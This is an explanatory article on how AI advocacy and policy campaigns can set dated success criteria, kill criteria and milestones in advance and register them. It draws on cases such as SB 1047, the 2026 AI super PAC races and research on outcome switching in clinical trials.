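# Success criteria and kill criteria set in advance for AI advocacy and policy projects

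## What it means to decide in advance when a project has succeeded or should stop

A success criterion is an observable result, with a date, that a project decides before it starts will count as success. A kill criterion is a condition, also set in advance, that ends the project if it is met. Drug trials and venture investors have used such rules for decades. Some funders of political work on artificial intelligence (AI) now want them too, because a campaign can describe almost any result as progress after the fact.

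California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models test them for the ability to cause critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In a press release titled *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the veto a "setback" but also said that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage". Both may well be true. But if a signed bill would have been a success and a vetoed one is an advance, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted as failure. An outsider also cannot tell whether advancing the issue was an aim from the start or a consolation found afterwards.

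Even an election result can count as a success or a failure, depending on what a project set out to achieve. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that two rival camps spent that sum on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. They worked through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Groups that want stronger rules, including Public First Action, spent $19 million to elect him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. Leading the Future succeeded if its goal was to defeat Bores, but failed if its goal was to keep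 advocates for regulation out of the seat. For the groups that backed Bores, the same result was a failure if they wanted him in particular and a success if they wanted any advocate for regulation.

Groups with a stake in the races offered their own interpretations of the results. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had polled in single digits until the attacks began, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Leading the Future said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom either camp had supported in the closest races of the November general election lost, and that Public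 First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

A criterion written before the vote takes away most of this freedom. (It takes away more if the project lodges a dated copy with somebody outside, a practice known as pre-registration.)

### The projects and who pays for them

AI advocacy and policy projects take several forms. Some lobby for a particular bill, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice did when they sponsored SB 1047. Policy research projects produce reports, briefings and draft legal text that officials may or may not use. Public campaigns try to change public opinion or show it to politicians through petitions and phone calls. Placement programs put people with technical training into legislative offices and agencies, often paying their salaries for a year or two. Election spending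 is only marginally part of the field, but it is a useful source of cases because the sums are largely public and the results arrive on a known day.

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the research and placement work. US tax law limits how much charities can lobby and bars them from election campaigns, so many groups keep a sister organization, a 501(c)(4), that can lobby freely and need not name its donors. Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), called Build American AI. Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending, argues that layering money this way obscures where it came from.

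The largest sums come from the industry. Stan reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman is another of its main donors. On the other side, the AI developer Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. All of these donors have a commercial stake in the rules that result. This matters for success and kill criteria because the funder is usually the only party that can insist on them, and if a donor is undisclosed, nobody can ask them what was agreed.

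### An example: one bill, three sessions

Suppose a small nonprofit wants its state to pass a law requiring frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The state's legislature sits from January to the end of May, and a bill that has not passed by then must start again the next year. The nonprofit plans to campaign through the 2027, 2028 and 2029 sessions. It has a director, three other staff and an unpaid board of five, and a foundation has promised it $600,000 a year.

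The campaign's theory of change is the chain of events through which its activities are supposed to achieve its goal. Staff brief legislators, one of whom introduces the bill. Committees approve it, both chambers pass it and the governor signs it. Developers then publish their frameworks, outsiders read them and complain about the weak ones, and the developers take more care. Any of these steps can fail, as when the governor vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it.

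Evaluators distinguish a project's outputs, which are the things it produces, from its outcomes, which are the changes it is trying to bring about in the world. These terms are common in development aid, where OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) is a standard reference. For example, a briefing is an output and an amended bill is an outcome. The campaign for SB 1047 produced outputs without achieving its intended outcome. When Newsom vetoed the bill, the sponsors' joint press release, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), reported that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office and over 7,000 had signed a petition.

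People are tempted to count outputs because a project can nearly always deliver them. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now writes and consults on decision-making, explains the danger with an example from Astro Teller, the head of Google's innovation lab X. Someone plans to earn money by having a monkey juggle flaming torches on a pedestal. Building the pedestal first feels like progress, but everyone already knew it could be built, and having built it makes it harder to give up when the monkey proves untrainable. In an interview with Deloitte, Duke called this "false progress". In the hypothetical campaign, the fifty briefings correspond to the pedestal, and the hard part might be persuading a committee chair who has never let a technology bill through.

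Meeting a success criterion shows that an outcome happened, but whether the project caused it is a separate and usually harder question. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project, and nobody can observe the latter. Lasher was expected to beat Bores anyway, Rogelberg notes, and had the support of a $10 million contribution from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. So even if Leading the Future had named Bores's defeat in advance as its success criterion, we would learn little from its being met about what the $8 million bought.

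### Five kinds of commitment

The hypothetical campaign could bind itself in five different ways, and people often run them together.

| Term | In the campaign | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | By June 30, 2029, the governor has signed a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and fines those that do not | The campaign counts as a success |
| Milestone | By March 31, 2027, a legislator from the majority party has introduced the bill | The campaign is on course; a miss is a warning |
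| Tripwire | At any time before June 30, 2029, the bill's author accepts an amendment that removes the fines | The board meets within two weeks to review the campaign, and may let it go on |
| Kill criterion | By May 31, 2028, fewer than two committees have voted to approve the bill | The campaign ends |
| Sunset rule | June 30, 2029 arrives | The campaign ends unless the board votes to renew it |

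A single event can fill more than one of these roles, depending on what people have promised to do in response. Approval by two committees in 2028 could be a milestone, in which case missing it means the staff are behind but doesn't commit them to any action. The board could instead make the same miss a tripwire and promise to meet, or make it a kill criterion and promise to stop the project.

Kill criteria and sunset rules are both stopping rules, meaning rules fixed in advance for when to stop, but they set opposite defaults. A campaign with a kill criterion continues unless something bad happens, while one with a sunset rule closes unless somebody acts to keep it open, however well or badly it has gone.

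Missing the success criterion is also different from meeting the kill criterion. Suppose three committees approve the bill in 2028 and it then dies without a floor vote. The campaign has not succeeded, but the kill criterion does not require it to stop. Most campaigns are probably in this position most of the time, which is why milestones and tripwires are worth having.

### Duke's rule and the five parts of a criterion

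The best-known advice on writing kill criteria comes from Annie Duke, who says a good criterion combines "a state and a date" (Coaching for Leaders, *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke*). Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives a template: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." Duke also suggests attaching a list of "unlesses" to a goal. For example, a poker player keeps playing unless their losses reach a set sum, better players sit down, or they get tired.

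Deciding early is meant to guard against escalation of commitment, the habit of continuing to invest in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Duke gives two main reasons for this habit. People hate to write off the time and money they have spent, and what they do becomes part of who they are, so quitting feels like a loss of self. The second reason seems especially relevant to advocates, many of whom took the job because they believe in the cause.

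Goals can make people worse at deciding when to stop. In an interview with McKinsey, *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, Duke described a study of New York taxi drivers by Colin Camerer, Richard Thaler and others. Most of the drivers set themselves a daily earnings target, so they went home early when fares were plentiful and stayed out for hours when fares were scarce. They would have earned more by doing the reverse. A campaign whose only written target is a signed law may likewise keep going when it has little chance of progress. Duke sells a book and a course on the subject, and experimenters have separately tested the claim that writing down limits in advance cures the problem.

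Duke's template suits one person deciding about a job or a poker game. "I" makes the decision, and everybody knows what quitting involves. In the hypothetical campaign there is a director, a board, a foundation and a legislator whose name is on the bill, and they may disagree about all of it. A criterion for an organization therefore needs five parts: an observable state, a threshold, a date, the decision that follows and the person who decides. The campaign's kill criterion, written out in full, might read:

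> If fewer than two legislative committees have voted to approve the bill by May 31, 2028, the nonprofit will stop work on it within 60 days and offer to return the unspent grant to the foundation. The board chair will decide from the legislature's public record whether the condition is met.

The state is a recorded committee vote in favor, and the threshold is two such votes. The other parts are explicit in the text. The criterion fails if any part is missing, and each missing part makes it fail in a different way.

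A kill criterion that doesn't name an observable state might be that the campaign will stop if the bill "lacks momentum", but people who look for momentum can always find it. Partway through the 2026 primaries, a strategist for Leading the Future told Fox News that "recent success" had allowed the group to expand. Readers can't tell from that statement what results would have counted as poor.

Thresholds go wrong when nobody has specified what is being counted. After the November 2026 elections, Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White is a persistent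 critic of the industry, but anyone can check the count against published results. If Fairshake had promised beforehand to win two-thirds of the races that independent analysts rated as competitive, it would have missed that target. It could hardly have missed a target of winning 90 percent of its races if it was free to choose which races to count.

A missing date is the easiest gap in a criterion to overlook. After the New York primary, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that it was "still pretty early" to call either camp's strategy a complete success or failure. That was fair in June 2026, but if the criterion has no date, someone could say the same just as fairly in 2030. Duke's own examples have this gap. One of them, in Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, is to pursue a sales lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room". It sets no deadline,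 so a hopeful salesperson could keep trying for years.

A criterion that doesn't specify a decision is only a forecast. A lesser fault is to specify only a conversation. Duke recommends a method that the investor Ron Conway uses with founders whose companies are struggling. They agree on what success would look like in the near future and write that down as kill criteria. If the founder misses the benchmarks, they have "a serious discussion about quitting". This may be wise, and with a proud founder it may be the most that anyone can get. In the terms used here, though, these benchmarks are tripwires, because missing them leads to a discussion and not necessarily to stopping. A board that mistakes a tripwire for a kill criterion will discover the error when the staff are in the room arguing for one more session.

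The campaign's criterion should also name who decides whether it has been met. Duke suggests enlisting a "quitting coach" to hold people to their criteria, which helps an individual, but a coach has no power to close a nonprofit. If the criterion names nobody, the decision falls by default to the director, whose salary depends on the answer. Even an honest director would have to interpret the criterion. Suppose that in May 2028 one committee approves the bill and a second sends it forward without a recommendation, as some legislatures allow. Whether that counts as one approval or two is arguable, so someone with no stake in the answer should decide.

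## What registering a criterion adds to writing it down

The campaign's kill criterion now has all five parts, but it exists only in the nonprofit's files. If someone changed "two committees" to "one committee" in April 2028, the foundation would have no way to know. Pre-registration lets someone outside the project compare a dated copy of the criteria with what the project later reports.

### How trial registration works

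Medicine has the longest experience with registering criteria. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they began enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that started enrolling after July 1, 2005. The current version, ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, requires 24 items of information in a registry that anyone can search for free, including the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the main measure researchers will use to judge the treatment. Registering when the paper is ready for submission does not count. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, keeps old versions of its entries, so updating an entry does not erase the original.

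The rule is meant partly to stop researchers from choosing the measure after seeing the data. Medical trials often specify a dozen or more outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each of 14 outcomes has an independent 5 percent chance of looking like a real effect. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51 percent, so researchers who can pick the outcome afterwards could report success for a useless drug about half the time. Real outcomes tend to move together, which lowers the figure.

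This is called outcome switching. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, it includes dropping a registered primary outcome, adding an unregistered one, swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one, and changing when the outcome is measured. Advocates can make all of these changes without any data. Williams, a consultant who has written on evaluating advocacy, points out that advocates call endorsements, favorable proposals, votes and laws "wins", often without defining the word. A campaign that runs for three legislative sessions will nearly always have at least one of these to report.

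### Three claims that people run together

Advocates of registration tend to claim that it makes people think harder about their goals, lets others detect changes, and prevents such changes. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

Better thinking does not require a registry, because a private memo would force the same choices. Having someone ask hard questions may matter more than writing a memo. In Candid's *Why Evaluate an Advocacy Effort?*, a grantmaker recalls that grantees used to answer questions about evaluation with a pile of press clippings, but understood much better what winning takes after working with evaluators. This is one funder's impression of its own program. Registration could even make thinking worse. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a debate about registration in research on language technology, raises the worry that people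 who register an idea become more invested in it and let that affect how they read their results. If so, registering a success criterion could encourage the escalation of commitment that a kill criterion is supposed to stop.

Detection is the strongest of the three, but it is not unique to registration. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that researchers can show they did not fish for a result by publishing their data and materials and reporting how the result holds up under other analyses. But a campaign has no dataset for outsiders to reanalyze, and there is no record of what its staff were aiming for in 2027 unless somebody wrote it down and somebody else kept a copy.

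A dated copy is useful only if people look at it, and in science they mostly don't. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34.3 percent of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. To help with checking, they offer software that uses a language model to compare a registration with the finished paper and shows the user the passages behind each judgment, though they are still evaluating it. Checking a campaign's criteria should take less work, since they should fit on a page.

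### Registered trials still switch outcomes

The claim that registration prevents changes has been tested most directly. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes reported in every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015 with those the researchers had specified before the trial began. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

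The 67 trials had specified 915 outcomes in advance. The papers left out 386 of them, or 42 percent, and added 365 new ones without saying that they were new. Primary outcomes fared better than secondary ones, but 13 of the trials failed to report at least one primary outcome anywhere. (An earlier tally of the same trials, quoted in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, gives 354 left out and 357 added.)

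All five journals were listed as endorsing a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials that broke the standard.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published them online, but criticized the project's method |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Published them as online comments and corrected one trial |
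| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Would not ordinarily consider letters that only point out missing secondary outcomes |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Printed them after 150 days on average and left the replies to the trials' authors |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Any interested reader could compare the documents |

The last of these responses is less reasonable than it sounds, because the comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is important but "not an altar at which to worship". This missed the complaint, because the reporting standard allows changes as long as authors declare them. The team took part in the dispute it described, but it put the correspondence and its coding of every outcome online, where the journals could challenge its account.

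Five journals over six weeks is a small sample, but larger samples show the same pattern. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles and estimated that 29 to 37 percent of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. That figure includes an unknown number of changes that the researchers disclosed. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had switched a primary outcome, and none of the 23 papers mentioned the switch. Reminding peer reviewers about registrations doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment described in the 2023 review, journals sent reviewers information about a study's registration, and this had no effect on discrepancies.

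These studies have no unregistered trials to compare with, so they don't show that registration is useless. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison in economics. It examined 15,992 test statistics from experiments in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Brodeur and Cook's earlier abstract reports no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered studies, but significantly less p-hacking in registered studies that had a complete analysis plan. Researchers who write complete plans may just be more careful. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a vague registration doesn't restrict the analysis much. Likewise, a campaign that registers "momentum" as its criterion can still decide afterward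 what counts as success.

### What is different about a campaign

A clinical trial has hundreds of patients, so its registered outcome has a known error rate, but a campaign may have only one bill. Registering the campaign's criterion can show that nobody changed it later, but meeting it once is still not evidence that the campaign caused the outcome. A foundation with twenty registered campaigns could learn more by counting how many met their criteria, including those that ended quietly without a press release. Trial registries also reveal studies that nobody published.

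Political plans also have to change. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argue that interim goals are at best loose guides and that good advocates succeed by adapting to events. This is a strong argument against registering tactics, but a much weaker one against registering ends. The nonprofit can switch from briefings to phone calls, or find a new author for its bill, without changing the criterion that the governor signs a law with fines in it. If it decides to accept a law without fines, it has changed its goal, and the foundation would presumably want to know that.

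Opponents can read a public record, and this is the hardest difference to get around. A drug trial rarely has an adversary who could alter the result by studying the registry entry. *Pushing for Change* (Adrien, Bergo and Schlangen, 2021), which draws on work in sensitive advocacy, found that campaigns for contested changes often face organized opponents who work to undermine them. If the nonprofit published its kill criterion, the industry's lobbyists would learn that they could end the campaign by keeping the bill from winning a second committee vote before June 2028. The legislator carrying the bill would learn that the nonprofit might abandon it with a year to go.

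### Four places to keep the record

The nonprofit doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and telling nobody.

| Arrangement | Who can check it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private note | Only people inside the nonprofit | Almost nothing, but it proves nothing to anyone else |
| Sealed, time-stamped record | Nobody until the nonprofit opens it, then anyone who sees the document | An hour or so of work, and outsiders must trust the nonprofit to open it |
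| Record held by the funder | The foundation | Some candor, if the staff think that a missed target will cost them the next grant |
| Public record | Anyone, at any time | Opponents and officials can read it too |

A sealed record uses a hash function, a public algorithm that turns any file into a short string of characters. The nonprofit adds a line of random text to its criteria, so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes only the string, somewhere that fixes the date. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, and changing a single comma would produce a different string. When the nonprofit later opens the document, anyone can run the algorithm and check whether the result matches the published string. A project could still seal one version with a threshold of two committees and another with a threshold of one, then open whichever suited it, so it should number its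 sealed records in public and say when it will open them.

A simpler option is to restrict who can see a registration, which research repositories usually allow. *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023) mentions this option for researchers who fear that others will steal their ideas. The medical editors' group ICMJE treats hidden registration in a "lock box" as inadequate, partly because patients and ethics boards need to know which trials are under way. That reason doesn't apply to a campaign, which has no patients to recruit. A group can also share a document on conditions, as Rethink Priorities did when it asked readers of its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to follow a policy on passing on its contents. This takes little effort, but it relies on every reader's good faith.

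A record held by the funder suits most grants, though the funder is not a neutral party. The program officer who recommended the grant may want a success almost as much as the director does, and the two of them can agree to a softer target over lunch. (What funders in AI governance actually ask for is a separate matter.)

Public records have another drawback for groups that work closely with officials. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* that 70 percent of its work consists of memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker and kept private to build trust. In a government where three or four people decide AI policy and all know each other, a group that damages one relationship may lose its access altogether. An official who has used a group's wording would probably not like to read on the group's website that it had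 planned for this. CeSIA has an interest in this argument, since the essay also suggests that funders undervalue work they cannot see. One commenter replied that nobody criticizes invisible work or sees it fail, so mistakes go uncorrected and a clumsy group can damage other groups' access to officials without finding out.

A sealed record answers much of that objection. The group could seal its proposed wording before the official text appears, then open the record only to its funder or an outside evaluator, who could check whether the wording made it into the text. The official would never have to see anyone claim credit. It also helps to write criteria about events, such as "the governor has signed the law", because a criterion about influence, such as "we have persuaded the committee chair", might embarrass the chair and end a friendship.

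It seems best for the hypothetical campaign to publish its success criterion, since everybody already knows it wants the bill to pass, and to seal the kill criterion and the tripwire. The campaign can give the foundation a copy of everything, but one copy should be authoritative. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of pre-specified outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A nonprofit with a grant application, a board memo and a website could easily end up with conflicting versions too.

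### How to change a criterion honestly

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) say of registered studies in psychology that sticking to a plan is not always possible or even desirable. Changing the plan does harm when researchers don't disclose it, because readers then assume the study followed the plan. The COMPare team added two outcomes at the end of its own project and disclosed this in the paper.

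Recent studies of AI show why it matters how researchers disclose changes to a registered plan. *Frontier Lag* (2026) registered one language model for extracting data from papers, then used another to save money. It reported this openly, but readers have to request the register of smaller deviations, so they must trust the researchers' judgment of what is small. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) is stricter. Its registration defined in advance which changes were permissible and required a new registration for any others. Its appendix gives the date and reason for each change, along with the results the researchers had already seen when they made it. One of its rules still had a gap, which the researchers noticed only after the results were in. A claim failed under the more general reading of the rule and was inconclusive under the other. They applied the more general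 reading and disclosed the problem.

The campaign's kill criterion has a similar gap, because its wording leaves open whether a committee's approval in 2027 still counts toward the two approvals once the bill has to start again. The board should settle that before the 2027 session opens, while nobody knows which answer will be convenient.

A workable amendment rule for the campaign would require each change to carry a date, a reason, the name of whoever approved it and a note of what the project knew at the time. The record would keep the old wording beside the new. Each change would also have to be made before anyone knows the result. That point is harder to identify in politics than in medicine, because lobbyists count votes for weeks before a committee meets, while researchers can often avoid seeing a trial's data until the end. A fixed cutoff avoids disputes about timing. For a criterion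 that depends on the 2028 session, amendments would close on the day that session opens.

Suppose that in November 2027 the legislature's leaders announce that a single joint committee will hear all technology bills from January. The board adds this entry to the record:

> December 6, 2027. Under the new rules only one committee will vote on the bill, so it cannot win the approval of two. The kill criterion now applies if the joint committee has not approved the bill by May 31, 2028. The date, the decision and the person who decides stay the same. We do not know who will sit on the joint committee. The board approved this change today and sent the foundation a copy.

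This amendment is legitimate because the reason for it came from outside the campaign, and the old wording would have shut down even a campaign that was doing well. Since both versions are in the record, the foundation can object that a single approval is an easier test than two.

Suppose instead that the committees stay as they were. By May 22, 2028, one has approved the bill and the chair of the other has refused to schedule a vote. The director proposes changing "two" to "one" because the committee that approved the bill is the most powerful in the legislature. If so, that was also true in December, when nobody mentioned it. Even if the director sincerely believes the argument, the amendment is illegitimate because everyone now knows that the campaign will end unless the threshold is changed.

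If the board still thinks that stopping would be a mistake, it should leave the criterion unchanged, record that the campaign has met it, and write down why it is continuing. The foundation can then see that the board has broken its commitment and decide whether to keep funding the campaign.

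## Turning a theory of change into dated milestones with probabilities

The campaign's kill criterion comes due at the end of May 2028, seventeen months after the first session opens, and its success criterion more than a year later. By May 2028 the foundation will have paid out about $850,000, so the board needs earlier signs of whether the plan is working. Milestones can provide those signs. Setting them takes four steps: writing out the causal chain, finding the link most in doubt, naming what people would see if that link held, and attaching a date and a probability.

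### From a causal chain to five milestones

It helps to write each link as an action by someone outside the campaign, such as a committee chair putting the bill on the committee's calendar, rather than something the staff control, such as giving another briefing. The campaign's chain might look like this, with probabilities invented for the example.

| Link | What anyone could see | Date | Chance if the link above held on time |
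|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A majority-party legislator has introduced the bill | March 31, 2027 | 90% |
| Hearing | The technology committee has held a public hearing on it | May 31, 2027 | 40% |
| Committee votes | Two committees have voted to approve it | May 31, 2028 | 70% |
| Floor votes | Both chambers have passed it in the same session | May 31, 2029 | 60% |
| Signature | The governor has signed it with the fines still in it | June 30, 2029 | 75% |

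The chance that all five links hold on time is about 11 percent (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75), even though four of the five are each more likely than not to hold. A director who has told donors that the bill has a good chance may find this estimate uncomfortable.

The chance of a signed law is somewhat higher than 11 percent, because the campaign can miss a milestone and recover. If the chair refuses a hearing in 2027, the bill might still get one in 2028. Suppose the staff think that the chance of two committee approvals would then be 20 percent instead of 70. The chance of two approvals, seen from the start, is 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 36 percent, and the chance of a signed law is about 16 percent. (This treats a bill with no sponsor by March 2027 as lost.)

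The same arithmetic shows which milestones are worth watching. Finding a sponsor raises the chance of a law only from 16 to 18 percent, because the campaign was already likely to find one, so the board would learn much only if the campaign failed to. The board would learn far more from the hearing, because the chance of a law rises to about 32 percent if the committee holds one in 2027 and falls to 9 percent if it doesn't. Completing fifty briefings would barely change the estimate, since the staff could give them whether or not the chair was willing to act.

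A good milestone is an event that probably wouldn't happen if the step it tests in the theory of change had failed. A friendly meeting with the committee chair is a poor milestone, because chairs also have friendly meetings with people whose bills they plan to block. In some legislatures a hearing may also be just a courtesy, so a scheduled vote would be a better milestone.

The campaign could word its predictions the way staff do at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes the format, in which staff state a confidence level, a prediction and a time, preferably a calendar date rather than "in one year". Staff have also used it for results that don't appear in any public record. For example, one prediction gave a 75 percent chance that an expert the funder trusts would think a grantee's work "very good"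 after two years. That is still a matter of opinion, but it comes from someone other than the forecaster, and the funder can ask for it on a known day.

Someone must also be able to tell on the chosen date whether the milestone was met. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a forecast that nobody could score. GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities, gave a 60 percent chance that by April 2023 its estimate for a water treatment program would reach at least six to eight times the cost-effectiveness of giving cash. When April came, it did not have enough new data to update the estimate. After reviewing its forecasts as a group, GiveWell also concluded that it and the organizations it funds are often too optimistic about timelines. Most projects can correct for this by allowing a few more months. But when a legislature closes in May, a bill that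 misses the session by a week usually has to wait until the next year, so staff should forecast whether each event will happen in a given session, not how many weeks it will take.

The milestones end at the signature because the success criterion does. Under the theory of change, developers would then publish frameworks and take more care, but all five milestones could be met without anyone learning whether that part is true.

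### Why the hardest link comes first

The hearing is the least likely step in this chain because it depends on a chair who has never let a technology bill through. Astro Teller's story of the monkey and the pedestal is an argument for working on that step first. Training the monkey is the hard part of the project, and building its pedestal is the easy part. In *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016), Teller suggests that people nonetheless start with the pedestal because their boss will eventually ask for an update, and a finished pedestal makes a better answer than a list of reasons why the monkey is hard to train. Many advocacy groups face the same pressure from funders who want annual reports.

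Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project at X to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Building the core technology was relatively straightforward. Nobody knew whether the fuel could compete on cost, so the team concentrated on that question. X would stop investing if the team couldn't show within five years that a competitive cost was possible. The team eventually closed the project itself. Teller runs X and is describing its culture at its best, and nobody can say whether Foghorn would have succeeded with more time. But the example shows that testing the hard part involves finding the one question everything else depends on and limiting how long to spend answering it.

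A campaign cannot copy this exactly, because the legislature fixes the order of events and no committee will hear a bill that nobody has introduced. But the campaign can choose the order of its own work. Before it commissions a poll, designs a website or recruits a coalition, the director can ask the chair's staff what it would take to get a hearing, and ask former members of the committee why earlier technology bills died. If they say the chair will never agree, the campaign could look for a route through another committee while it still has most of its money. The poll, website and coalition can wait, because "you can always build the pedestal", as Teller says in a remark quoted by Business Insider. The chair will want to see a draft, so some of the pedestal has to come first, but a two-page outline would do.

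In her interview with Deloitte, Annie Duke treats "low-hanging fruit" as another name for pedestals. That is a little too strict for politics, where an early endorsement can make the next legislator easier to persuade. An endorsement is worth getting first if it makes the chair more likely to act, but it can wait if it would only be something to list in the annual report.

In one respect, the chair's support is a harder problem than Foghorn's fuel. The cost of making fuel from seawater doesn't depend on who won the last election, but a chair who agrees in January can lose the post or back out by April. The campaign therefore has to test the chair's support again each session.

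### A climate group's plan

Advocacy groups rarely publish plans with probabilities in them. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, published one in 2026. Lewars's firm, Ultra Philanthropy, had developed it the year before with a US climate advocacy group. The firm sells this kind of work, and Lewars recommends that most people who give over $1 million a year hire a consultant or advisory firm to do it. The plan is still useful because readers can examine the targets themselves.

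| Target | Probability |
|---|---|
| Protect the credit subsidy of the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office and defend other department funding | 25% |
| Protect access to a tax credit for advanced geothermal and nuclear power through at least 2029, with "viable" restrictions on foreign entities | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
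| Pass a reworked carbon border adjustment, a charge on imports based on their emissions, in the 2027–28 Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an Energy Act with "meaningful regulatory reform" in 2027 or 2029 | 2027: House 15%, Senate 30%; 2029: House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan permitting bill, "slim or full", in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork to pass one in the 2027–28 Congress | 75%, provided Democrats control the House |

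Nearly all of these are outcomes. The group could instead have promised fifty meetings with lawmakers, a target it was sure to meet. Lewars contrasts the plan with a report from another grantee, which presented 20 policy recommendations as an achievement. When somebody asked, it turned out that officials had fully or partly adopted only a fifth of them.

The published plan gives the PROVE IT Act a 20 percent chance of passing the House and a 30 percent chance of passing the Senate, but no figure for passing both, which it must do to become law. If the votes are independent, or if the Senate figure assumes the House has already passed the bill, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. But votes in the two chambers are seldom independent, because the same lobbying and the same president affect both. If the House would pass the bill only in cases where the Senate would too, the chance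 of both is 20 percent. A donor therefore can't tell from the plan whether the chance is closer to 6 percent or 20 percent.

The ambiguity also affects partial success. If the figures are separate, the chance that at least one chamber passes the bill is between 30 and 50 percent, depending on how closely the votes are linked. A group that counted passage by one chamber as a win would have a much easier target than one that needed both. A group can fix this by adding a third probability, for the event that matters most, and stating how it would count passage by one chamber alone. The campaign's table avoids the problem by treating passage by both chambers as one event.

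Other targets leave room for argument about whether they were met. "Protect" could mean keeping all of the loan subsidy or half of it. People could also reasonably disagree about whether reform is "meaningful" or restrictions are "viable". The group could fix this by adding a threshold, such as the subsidy staying above a stated dollar amount.

One target, forecast at 65 percent, has since been met. Congress passed a large permitting bill in late 2026, and President Trump signed it on December 3, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The fallback applied only if the bill failed, so it should count as neither a hit nor a miss. It would have been hard to score anyway, because "groundwork laid" is too vague for an outsider to check.

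The forecast looked bad a month earlier. Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and Law360's *Senate Permitting Bill May Sink Beneath Blue Wave* (2026) reported that the bill's chances had "plummeted". The Senate passed it 62 to 33 about two weeks later. A donor reviewing the plan in the first week of November would have had good reason to write this target off. (Whether a bad month should end a project is a separate question, about the cost of stopping too early.)

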